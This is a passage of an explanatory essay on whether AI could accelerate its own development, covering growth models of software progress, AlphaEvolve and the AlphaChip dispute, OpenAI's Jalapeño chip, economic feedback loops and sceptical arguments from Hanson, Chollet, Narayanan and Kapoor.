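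Forethought expects high running costs to be a temporary handicap, since better software would lower them. Chan and colleagues think that, after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the workforce by 100 within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

To show that the size of the workforce matters, Chan and colleagues ask what would happen if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. Progress would probably slow dramatically. This is a fair point about companies' current researchers, but weaker evidence about what another 20 million would add, since the most promising ideas may already have people working on them.

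### When the loop fizzles and when it explodes

A sudden increase in staff would raise the pace of research once. For the pace to keep rising, each improvement has to add researchers faster than the remaining problems get harder. Forethought illustrates this with an imaginary AGI that writes research papers.

At the start, the chips can run one AGI, which writes one paper a month. Its papers reduce the computing power an AGI needs, and two papers are enough to halve it. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AGIs, which together write two papers a month.

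Suppose ideas then become much harder to find, so that the next halving takes six papers and the one after that eighteen. Two AGIs need three months to write six papers, and four AGIs need four and a half months to write eighteen. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last, which Forethought calls a "fizzle".

Now suppose the second halving takes only three papers and the third four and a half. Ideas are still getting harder to find, but two AGIs finish the second round in a month and a half, and four finish the third in a little over a month. Each round takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so in theory infinitely many rounds would fit into eight months, though physical limits would stop the process long before that.

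If each round took exactly twice as many papers as the last, every round would last two months and progress would continue at a steady rate. Forethought measures this relationship with r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research done so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fizzles if it is below 1.

Software progress can be fast even if each doubling takes longer than the last. Forethought works through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. Forethought very roughly estimates that the best systems of 2025 were improving about that much each year with the help of more and better chips. If r were 3, the doublings after the first would take 19 days, 12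 days, then about a week.

### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues put the same argument into an equation that economists use for innovation in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, E is the amount of research labour, and dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If λ is lower, the speed less than doubles, for example because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

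The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed staff improves the software by the same percentage every year, however good it already is. If β is 1, the same staff adds the same absolute amount each year, so the percentage improvement halves each time the software level, A, doubles.

With human researchers, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all the research, E depends on A. Suppose first that A measures how cheaply a model runs. Doubling A then doubles the number of AI researchers that fit on the chips. Alternatively, suppose that A measures how cheaply a developer can train a model of a given ability. Doubling A then yields a more capable model instead of more copies, and Chan and colleagues assume that this too doubles the effective amount of research labour. They admit that this assumption is questionable. In both cases E = kA, where k is a constant,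 and substituting kA for E gives:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = c × A^(1+λ−β)

Here c is another constant, equal to k^λ. Dividing both sides by A turns the speed into a growth rate:

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as the software improves; if λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. Progress therefore accelerates when r = λ/β is greater than 1. In Forethought's story, λ is 1 because twice as many AGIs write twice as many papers. The fizzle has a β of about 1.58 and an r of 0.63, and the explosion has a β of about 0.58 and an r of 1.71.

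For their own example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three fields of AI research (the estimates have wide margins of error). The difference between them is 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76 per cent as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, the first nine take:

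4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then the software is 512 times better than at the start, and progress is more than ten times as fast. At ten times today's speed, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks.

With the slightly less favourable values λ = 0.8 and β = 1.0, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last. The same nine doublings then take about 75 months, and progress slows to less than a third of its original speed.

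| Doubling of software quality | Months it takes if λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | Months it takes if λ = 0.8, β = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Third | 2.6 | 5.9 |
| Fifth | 1.5 | 7.8 |
| Seventh | 0.9 | 10.3 |
| Ninth | 0.5 | 13.6 |
| **All nine** | **about 17** | **about 75** |

The λ value of 1.40 in the favourable case is somewhat doubtful. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, but Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to get in each other's way. With λ set to 1 and β lowered to keep r the same, progress still accelerates, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of 17.

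In another respect, the example is conservative because it starts from today's pace and leaves out the immediate boost from millions of new researchers. Forethought guesses this boost might cut the doubling time to a month or two. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden model this initial speed-up separately from r and include a limit on how good software can get.

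### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

AI has already sped up its own training a little. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is an agent that improves computer programs by trial and error. An engineer gives it a program, marks the parts it may rewrite, and supplies a second program to score each new version. Two Gemini models then suggest changes, with the faster one contributing many ideas and the stronger one fewer but better ones. AlphaEvolve stores the scored versions and gives the models earlier successes to build on.

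*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes using the AI system of the same name to speed up a kernel, a short program that tells a chip how to carry out one basic operation. This kernel multiplies large grids of numbers during Gemini's training. It has to cut the grids into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the grids and on fine details of the chip. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing tiles that made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the rule Google's experts had written. This took days of automated experiments, compared with the several months engineers would have needed. The faster kernel cut Gemini's total training time by 1 per cent.

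The overall gain is much smaller because AlphaEvolve's new rule sped up only the kernel, which accounts for a small part of the training time. Running 23 per cent faster cuts the kernel's own time by about 19 per cent. If that saved 1 per cent of the total, the kernel must have taken up only about 5 per cent of the training time. Even a kernel that took no time at all would therefore have shortened the training by only about 5 per cent, a limit described by Amdahl's law.

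Halving Gemini's training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent. To match a doubling time of 4.5 months in this way, Google would have to find one every two days. A software explosion would therefore need either a very large number of small improvements or some that affect the whole training process, such as a better architecture.

AI can make much larger gains on code that people have not already tuned. Clark describes a test in which Anthropic's models try to speed up the training of a small language model on an ordinary processor. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person would need four to eight hours to achieve a speed-up of 4 times. Leading companies' training code is probably closer to Google's kernel, which experts had already tuned, than to the starting code in that test.

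AlphaEvolve forms a complete loop, because it works better with stronger models and its discoveries make stronger models cheaper to train. Novikov and colleagues called the gains so far "moderate" and said that each cycle took months. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next AI chips. In two days, the system found better rules for deciding which data to keep in fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The update included no new figure for Gemini's training time.

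### What the case takes for granted

AlphaEvolve still depended on people to choose the problem, write the scoring program and put the result into use. The growth equation leaves out this human work. If even one essential step still needed a person, that step would hold up the rest, and research labour could not keep growing in proportion to A. Forethought replies that progress would speed up well before full automation, since people could spend all their time on whatever AI could not yet do. But Forethought and Chan and colleagues both start from full automation when they argue for a lasting acceleration on fixed chips.

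For simplicity, Chan and colleagues also leave compute for experiments out of the equation. Forethought suggests several ways millions of AI researchers could avoid long waits for chips. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI, for instance, forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers could also check every experiment for mistakes before running it and stop it as soon as they had learned enough. Or they could concentrate on work that needs little compute, such as improving the code around a finished model.

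Forethought concedes that these measures might slow research down. It also suggests that each past increase in compute may have given researchers new, easy discoveries that worked only at the larger scale. If so, those discoveries would run out on fixed hardware, and ideas would get harder to find faster than the historical record suggests.

Another assumption is that more copies of a model can substitute for better researchers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his version of the model, an explosion requires AI to become both cheaper to run and able to do more kinds of research task, each fast enough, and this happens in 49 per cent of his simulations. Chan and colleagues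 recognise that the same point could also help their case, because if one genius is worth more than any number of mediocre researchers, an improvement in ability could add more research labour than their equation allows.

The worked examples keep λ and β constant while software becomes 512 times better. Forethought defends this kind of steady relationship by comparing AI with other technologies. Over several decades, the cost of solar panels and transistors has fallen by a roughly constant proportion each time the total number produced doubled. That evidence is indirect because it concerns production more than research. Chan and colleagues add that economists have tested such equations mainly on growth of a few per cent a year, far slower than growth during an explosion would be.

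Everyone involved accepts that r must eventually fall below 1, because there is a limit to what software can achieve on a fixed set of chips. Forethought sees no reason to think this limit lies just above human ability. Humans were the first species on Earth clever enough to do science, but that doesn't mean they are the cleverest possible. The first systems able to automate AI research will probably also use far more computation in training than a human brain uses by adulthood, so there should be plenty of room to make their learning more efficient.

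Finally, the equation assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately. In the favourable example, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but a main training run can now take three months or more. The later doublings would have to come from much shorter training runs or from improvements that do not require a new run.

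## The view that chips, factories and money must join the loop

Some researchers expect a shortage of compute to slow AI research well before software reaches the limit of what a fixed set of chips can do. They think progress can keep accelerating only if AI also helps supply more and better hardware. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, so the past decade's fast software gains are weaker evidence about what would happen if chip deliveries stopped.

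The longer loops may also be better at sustaining an acceleration once it starts. In their 2025 article on the three loops, Davidson and colleagues estimated the chance that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself at about 50 per cent for software, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These estimates are subjective, but there is a plausible reason for their order. Better algorithms require new ideas, which get harder to find, whereas a second chip factory can follow the same plans as the first and produce as many chips.

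### From a chip design to a working data centre

To close the hardware loop, AI would have to speed up a long chain of work. The lead times below are rough figures for large projects, and some stages overlap.

| Stage | Usual lead time | What AI would have to do | What AI does now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip architecture | One to three years for a whole design | Choose the mix of calculating units, memory and connections | Writes design code and compares options for engineers |
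| Circuit layout | Weeks for each block of the chip | Arrange the components and wires | Places blocks and tunes the settings of design software |
| Verification | Months, alongside the design work | Find every serious error before manufacture | Writes tests and looks for untested cases |
| Manufacturing process | Two to three years for a new generation, then three months or more to make each chip | Find ways to make smaller or better transistors with fewer defects | Corrects the patterns that machines print on silicon and spots defects |
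| Factory equipment | One to two years from order to delivery | Design and build better machines, and more of them | Helps with simulation and maintenance |
| Factory construction | Two to four years | Plan the work and eventually direct robots | Helps with planning |
| Data centres | One to three years | Design, build and equip the site | Helps with planning and controls some cooling systems |
| Power | Several years for many new plants and grid connections | Build generators and power lines faster | Forecasts demand and helps operators run the grid |

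AI contributes most to the stages that people carry out on computers and has done much less for the physical ones, which also depend on a small number of suppliers. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and a chipmaker waiting for one gains little from finishing its factory early.

Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2020) observe in *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that slow design also forces engineers to guess what AI models will need two to five years ahead. They hoped that AI would shorten the design cycle, so that better chips would help to produce better AI, which would in turn help to produce better chips. They built a system for circuit layout, later named AlphaChip.

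### How AlphaChip lays out a chip

A block of a modern chip contains up to a few hundred macros, which are large components such as memory arrays, and millions of standard cells, the tiny circuits that carry out logical operations. A netlist lists which components have to be connected. Long wires slow signals down and waste power, so the designer has to position the components to keep the wires short without crowding too many of them into the same place.

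Mirhoseini and colleagues turned this into a one-player game and trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning. The board is an empty chip divided into a grid, averaging about 30 rows and 30 columns. On each turn the network places one macro in a cell, starting with the largest. It may not choose a cell where the macro would overlap another or push the density of components above 60 per cent. After the last macro, a simpler program places the standard cells in clusters, treating the connections between components as springs that pull them together.

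The network receives no reward until the layout is complete. It then gets a single number:

reward = −wirelength − 0.01 × congestion

To estimate the wirelength, the program draws the smallest rectangle around each set of connected components and takes half its perimeter. If a wire joins components at grid positions (1, 1), (4, 2) and (3, 6), the rectangle is 3 units wide and 5 high, so the estimate is 8. The program adds up these estimates for the whole block and scales the total. Congestion is the average crowding of wires in the busiest tenth of the grid.

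On one block of Google's AI chip, the TPU, AlphaChip's layout had a wirelength of 0.047 and a congestion of 0.87, for a reward of about −0.056. An older method scored 0.048 and 1.21, for a reward of about −0.060. Engineers want to know how fast the chip will run and how much power it will use, but industry software can take many hours to calculate this for one design. The network needs hundreds of thousands of practice layouts, so its reward uses wirelength and congestion instead.

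AlphaChip trains on older chips before laying out a new one. The researchers first trained part of the network to predict the reward of 10,000 layouts of five different blocks, then trained the whole network on up to 20 TPU blocks. After that, it could lay out an unfamiliar block in less than a second and improve the result with a few more hours of training. This use of experience is its main claimed advantage over older methods, which start afresh with every chip.

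Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that AlphaChip produced layouts as good as or better than those of human experts in under six hours, while the experts needed several weeks. They also compared it with simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout and accepts changes for the worse less and less often. Across five blocks, annealing produced layouts with 14.4 per cent more wirelength and 24.1 per cent more congestion than AlphaChip's, and it took 18 hours.

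Google later used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one generation of its TPU, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after that, according to *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024).

### The dispute over AlphaChip's results

Other chip designers doubted the results almost from the start, partly because Google did not release the TPU blocks behind them. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, compared the claims with two separate evaluations and concluded that AlphaChip did worse than human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. The later journal version, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, lists more specific faults. The six-hour figure leaves out the time spent training on 20 earlier blocks. Five test blocks are too few when measurements vary a lot between runs. The 2021 *Nature* version of the AlphaChip paper also reported better signal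 timing, although the reward does not measure timing.

Goldie and colleagues replied that the main independent evaluation, by a group at the University of California San Diego, had not tested their method, AlphaChip, properly. The group had not first trained it on earlier chips, which Goldie and colleagues compared to judging a Go program that had never seen a game. The group had also collected experience with 26 parallel programs instead of 512, stopped training too early, and used chip technologies much older than Google's. Goldie and colleagues cited a blind test inside Google in 2020, in which AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4 and another by 15 to 1, with a few ties. Licence terms prevented them from publishing the details.

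Markov also repeated allegations of research misconduct, which Goldie and colleagues deny. They note that *Nature* investigated his concerns and let the paper stand with an addendum. They also object that he co-wrote one of the two evaluations he relied on and worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, and that he disclosed neither fact.

The San Diego group then repeated its tests with most of these complaints in mind and reported the results in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, a revised version of Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023). The group started from the trained network that Google had released in 2024, ran about ten times as many parallel programs as before, used twice the recommended amount of training and added designs in more modern technology. It also improved its version of simulated annealing, which produced shorter wiring than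 AlphaChip in seven of nine cases and a better overall score on AlphaChip's own measure in six. AlphaChip did better on one measure of timing in six of the nine. On the larger designs, human experts beat AlphaChip in five cases out of six.

The methods differed more in computing time than in quality. For one processor design, Cheng and colleagues calculate that AlphaChip used the equivalent of about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with about 900 for annealing and fewer than 3 for a commercial tool from Cadence, which produced the shortest wiring.

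These are the best public tests, and they do not support the claim that AlphaChip is better than the older methods. They do not show whether it does better inside Google, where it can be trained on earlier versions of the chip it will lay out. Google could settle much of this by publishing results on shared designs, but neither Google nor DeepMind supplied any when Communications of the ACM asked. Google's repeated use of the layouts is good evidence that they are fit for production, but weaker evidence that no other method would have done as well.

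Researchers are still trying to improve the approach. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes AlphaChip as slow to learn from its practice layouts and proposes learning the reward from expert layouts. Such a reward might capture things experts care about that a formula for wirelength and congestion leaves out.

### OpenAI's nine-month chip

The most prominent recent case of AI-assisted chip design is Jalapeño, a chip for running trained models that OpenAI (2026) developed with the chip company Broadcom. OpenAI announced in June that the chip had gone "from design to production in nine months" and that OpenAI's own models had sped up the work. By August OpenAI had test results, and it reported in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that the chip does more AI work per unit of power than existing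 hardware and responds faster.

The nine months cover only part of the project. ServeTheHome (2026) reported that the engineers, speaking at a conference in August, counted them from the first detailed code for the circuits to tape-out, when designers send the finished plans to the factory. The analyst Peddie, in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño*, dates the start of the work to the middle of 2024 and the tape-out to November 2025, about 16 months later. OpenAI planned to begin deploying the chip at the end of 2026, about two and a half years after the work began. Even if AI had designed the chip almost instantly, more than a year of manufacturing, testing and installation would have remained.

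Tom's Hardware notes that the companies credit OpenAI's models with speeding up parts of the design and optimisation, but that it is unclear how extensively they used AI. *递归自我改进* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, attributes to OpenAI an improvement of up to about 14 per cent in power, performance and area, the three standard measures of a chip design, though this is a second-hand figure for the best case. Commercial design software has produced gains of a similar size. Samsung reportedly got 12 per cent more performance and 25 per cent lower power on one of its newest processes with a Synopsys tool that uses reinforcement learning.

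A gain of 14 per cent is valuable to a company that buys chips by the gigawatt, but it is small beside the growth in the number of chips. The world's AI compute is doubling every seven months, so ordinary growth adds 14 per cent in about six weeks. To accelerate that growth, AI would have to find similar gains in every generation of chips or make each generation arrive much sooner.

Jalapeño also leaves part of the loop open. It cannot train new models, so OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026). Google designs chips for both training and inference, Amazon and Microsoft have their own designs, and Anthropic confirmed in August that it wants to start designing chips too. Goldie and Mirhoseini left Google and founded Ricursive Intelligence, a start-up that aims to have AI design the chips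 that train better AI. None of these companies makes its own advanced chips at scale, so they all have to wait for the same few factories.

### Money as part of the loop

In the economic loop, revenue from better models pays for more chips. It can also pay for data, such as examples that experts write and check. Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of such a loop by multiplying the elasticities of its steps. A step's elasticity is the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%.

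Suppose that a 1 per cent rise in a model's capability raises revenue by 2 per cent, that each extra 1 per cent of revenue buys 0.9 per cent more compute, and that each extra 1 per cent of compute raises capability by 0.3 per cent. The strength of the loop is then:

2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.54

An initial improvement of 1 per cent leads to a further gain of 0.54 per cent, then 0.29 per cent, and so on. The gains shrink towards zero and total about 2.2 per cent, including the initial improvement. If the loop's strength were above 1, each gain would be larger than the last.

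Because the steps multiply, one blocked step can also disable the whole loop. If chipmakers are already selling everything they can produce, extra revenue mostly raises chip prices. In the example, that step's 0.9 might fall to 0.1, which would reduce the strength of the loop to 0.06 however much customers liked the new model.

Another weak point is the link between capability and revenue. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, such as skill at optimising AI training code, from "broad" ones that are useful across the economy. Narrow skills might be enough to keep the software loop going, but they would raise less money because few customers need faster training code. An AI company could therefore have a strong software loop but a weak economic one, at least until investors were willing to cover the shortfall in revenue.

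### Two sectors that accelerate only together

Several weak feedback loops can add up to a strong one. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), the economists Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model an economy in which research in each sector can make research in the others more productive, and higher output pays for more research in all of them. They find that growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

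With software alone, the test was whether r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. With several sectors, r becomes a table of numbers, which mathematicians call a matrix. The entry for the effect of sector j on sector i is:

M(i, j) = λ(i) × e(i, j) ÷ β(i)

Here e(i, j) is the percentage by which research effort in sector i rises when technology in sector j improves by 1 per cent. As before, λ describes how much extra effort speeds up research, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. In a single sector where research effort grows in proportion to technology, e is 1 and the formula gives λ/β, the r used earlier.

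The following numbers are invented, but show how two sectors can accelerate together when neither could alone:

| | Effect of a 1% improvement in software | Effect of a 1% improvement in hardware |
|---|---|---|
| **On software research** | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| **On hardware research** | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Suppose software is improving by 10 per cent a year and hardware by 8 per cent. If software had only itself to rely on, its improvement would supply enough extra research effort to sustain growth of 0.7 × 10 = 7 per cent. That is less than 10, so progress would slow down. Hardware alone could sustain only 0.6 × 8 = 4.8 per cent, and would slow down too. Once each also benefits from the other, the growth they can sustain is:

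- software: 0.7 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 11 per cent
- hardware: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8 per cent

Each figure is 1.1 times the sector's current growth rate, so both sectors speed up. This factor is the table's dominant eigenvalue, the largest number by which the table can multiply a mix of growth rates without changing the proportions between them. If it is above 1, there is a mix in which every sector receives more research effort than it needs to keep up its pace. If it is below 1, at least one sector falls behind whatever the mix, and eventually slows the others.

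Two sectors accelerate together if the product of their cross-effects exceeds the product of their shortfalls from 1. Software falls 0.3 short by itself and hardware falls 0.4 short, so the pair accelerates here, because 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 is more than 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If the cross-effects were only 0.3 and 0.2, their product would be 0.06, the dominant eigenvalue would be 0.9, and progress would die out. But if AI raised output and companies spent part of the proceeds on research, the entries in the table would rise, perhaps by enough to bring the eigenvalue above 1.

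Davidson, Halperin and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which software research is fully automated but only 5 per cent of research in other sectors is. Growth reaches a mathematical singularity, where it becomes infinite, within six years. This result holds even if some tasks resist automation, as long as AI takes over the others fast enough.

The most useful part of this result is that the other sectors need little automation, so hardware could contribute to an acceleration before AI can run chip factories by itself. The date is much less reliable because it depends on trends continuing far outside the observed range. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has good data on which research tasks will be hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest. Such growth equations also leave out delays, which would be longer here because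 a discovery about chips may have to wait years for a factory.

### How long compute can keep growing

Even without AI-run factories, the supply of compute is doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3-fold each year. AI companies have achieved this mostly by spending more. According to Chan and colleagues, they are investing a larger share of US national income than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did combined.

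Ten more doublings would take just under six years and multiply the world's AI compute by about a thousand. If chips became eight times as energy-efficient by then, AI would still need about 128 times as much electricity as it uses now. Power already limits some companies. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, reports that OpenAI has enough money and floor space for its data centres but is short of electricity. This is why OpenAI designed its Jalapeño chip to do as much work as possible per watt. When power is the limit, a chip that does twice as much work per watt doubles the compute a site can run without a new power station.

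Cunningham and colleagues list capital and the growth of the wider economy as further limits. Investment in AI cannot outgrow the economy indefinitely unless AI makes the economy grow faster, so the current pace of construction partly depends on investors' belief that it will.

Governments can also slow or break the loop. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips and the machines that make them, and Google had to check that it complied with export rules before it could publish AlphaChip's code. Most of the world's leading chips come from factories in Taiwan, where a war or blockade could stop production. Local authorities can refuse permission for data centres and power lines. More capable AI might help engineers find a better site or a cheaper design, but the company would still need permission to build.

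### Why software might still come first

Davidson and others who think software could be enough reply mainly that the software loop is much shorter, so much of a software explosion could happen before the first factory that AI helped design opens.

Software improvement would not have to rely on a fixed set of chips. In Chan and colleagues' favourable example, software becomes 512 times better in about 17 months. If the world's AI compute kept doubling every seven months, it would grow more than fivefold in that time, using only chips and buildings that people had already planned. The worst effects of a compute shortage might then never appear, or appear only after AI had far surpassed human researchers.

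This reply depends on whether small experiments remain a good guide as models grow, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion, and AI researchers would have to wait for new chips.

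## The view that progress will stay gradual

People who disagree about whether a software explosion would need new chips still expect AI to speed up its own development sharply at some point. Some sceptics deny that AI can make research or its own abilities accelerate. Others accept very fast progress inside AI companies but deny that the rest of society will change at that pace.

### Many tools and no single winner

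Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued an early version of the sceptical case in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog Overcoming Bias. The debate later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff.

Hanson expected AI to change the world much as farming and industry had, through many inventors who each improve one technology and give others something to build on. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with mechanical gears, which led to the steam engine and then to the railway. No one person could have gone straight from gears to a railway network. If useful ability is similarly spread across thousands of programs, data sets and companies, a system that improves at one thing still depends on other people's work for the rest.

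Under this argument, no single system will pull far ahead of the rest, but the whole industry could still speed up together. Hanson himself imagined very fast growth in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, which describes an economy of software copies of human brains that doubles in size about every month.

Yudkowsky thinks people combine their abilities badly, so a single mind can beat a large group. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by MIRI, the research institute where he works, he gives the example of a chess game that Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people who coordinated on an online forum, led by four chess masters. But the crowd was working together on one problem, whereas an economy gets much of its strength from people who work on different problems and exchange the results.

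A better reply is that one company could have that division of labour internally. If Chan and colleagues are roughly right that OpenAI's chips could run millions of AI researchers, some copies could specialise in data and others in training code, and they could share everything they found without contracts or patents. The company would still have to buy chips from the same few factories as its rivals, and those rivals could hire its staff and study its products.

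The evidence so far is mixed. A few general models now do work that once needed separate programs, which fits poorly with Hanson's picture of scattered ability. But several companies have such models, and Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect highly capable models to stay widely available (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026).

### What a brain can do without a civilisation

Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, went further in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He denied that AI could accelerate its own improvement, and he expected research to continue at roughly the same pace even with better AI. In a reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky quotes the essay at length and answers it point by point.

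One of Chollet's arguments starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result that no problem-solving method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. He concludes that general intelligence does not exist, only intelligence suited to particular problems, bodies and surroundings. A newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long, and children who grow up without human culture do not learn to speak. He argues that improving the brain alone would therefore achieve little, just as a faster conveyor belt does not by itself raise a factory's output.

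Yudkowsky answers the theorem with coin flips. If every possible sequence of heads and tails is equally likely, then even a thousand heads in a row give no information about the next flip, and no method of prediction can beat guessing. Real coins are more regular than that. One simple way to predict them is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as:

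(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives the next flip a 151/227 chance of being heads, or about two-thirds. The rule soon does well with any coin that has a fixed bias, whereas a program that always answers 73 per cent does well with only one particular coin. A person does better still, because they would notice if heads and tails strictly alternated, while the rule would treat that sequence as a fair coin. In a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others, and the theorem gives no reason to think that people have the most general one.

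Chollet's argument about surroundings is stronger. He says that most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, mathematics, computers and other people. He concludes that only a civilisation, working over a long time, could build an AI greater than an individual person, and that the AI would be one more contributor to that civilisation. He adds that people with exceptionally high IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world.

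Yudkowsky replies that human brains are all very similar, so the differences between them are a poor guide to a mind that is much larger or faster. He argues that someone who had seen only chimpanzees could have used the same reasoning to rule out a Moon landing. He also cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that had just taught itself to play Go at a superhuman level, though Go has fixed rules and a clear winner. These examples don't show how much experience an AI would need to do research. But today's models start with a large share of civilisation's written knowledge, unlike the isolated brains in Chollet's examples.

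Chollet's other main argument starts from the feedback loops he finds everywhere. Robots help make better robots, empires use their armies to gain the means for larger armies, and investors reinvest their profits. In each case, he argues, some other factor eventually limits the loop. This objection is still common. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, who sees "data and compute bottlenecks" as obstacles to self-improvement.

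Science is perhaps the closest observable thing to a self-improving AI, and Chollet thought physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the half-century before. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent science but blamed bureaucracy for the lack of acceleration. His main counterexample was world economic output, which has grown exponentially. That is good evidence against Chollet's claim that self-improving systems produce only linear or levelling-off progress. But growth at a steady percentage is not the kind of acceleration at issue, so it does little to support the idea of an intelligence explosion.

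A history of steady progress is in fact compatible with either outcome. In Chan and colleagues' growth equation, the growth rate of software is E^λ / A^β, where E is the amount of research labour and A is the quality of the software. If the number of human researchers rises by a constant percentage each year, software settles into steady growth too:

growth rate of software = (λ/β) × growth rate of the research workforce

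If the workforce grows by 4 per cent a year, the favourable values from the earlier example (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01) produce software growth of about 5.5 per cent a year, and the unfavourable values (0.8 and 1.0) produce 3.2 per cent. Neither rate would look like the start of an explosion. But once the software does the research itself, progress accelerates in the favourable case and slows in the unfavourable one. The difference depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, which economists have tried to measure directly.

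Chollet has revised his view of what AI can do. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 87.5 per cent on his ARC puzzles using a very large amount of compute. Earlier GPT models had taken four years to get from 0 to 5 per cent. Chollet called the jump "surprising and important" in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, and wrote that all intuition about AI capabilities would need updating. But he was writing about how well a model adapts to unfamiliar puzzles, and he did not withdraw his argument about feedback loops.

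### Laboratories, products and institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society profoundly but slowly. They expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades, because a new ability has to pass through several stages before it matters to most people. This argument would still apply even if AI research sped up a great deal.

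A laboratory first invents a method, such as the language model. A company builds a product around it, such as a code editor, and people learn to use the product. Finally, organisations and laws change so that people can make full use of it. In slides with the same title as the essay, Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as an example. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left everything else in place. The big gains came decades later, after they redesigned their factories around a separate motor for each machine.

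Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) give more recent cases in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. Air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the enormous cost. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users turned to them on any given day. But that figure rose dramatically once OpenAI released GPT-5 with a feature that chose the model automatically. The low use was therefore due partly to a badly designed menu, which a company can fix in a single release, and not only to slow-changing human habits.

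Faster invention might do little to speed up the adoption of new technology. Suppose a new medical ability takes four years to invent, one year to turn into a product and eight years for hospitals to reorganise around, or thirteen years in all. If AI makes the first stage twelve times faster, so that it takes four months, the total only falls to nine years and four months. Someone can therefore expect explosive progress in laboratories but slow change in hospitals. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* takes roughly this position. It accepts that models will improve faster but suspects that better models will not remove many of the barriers to using them.

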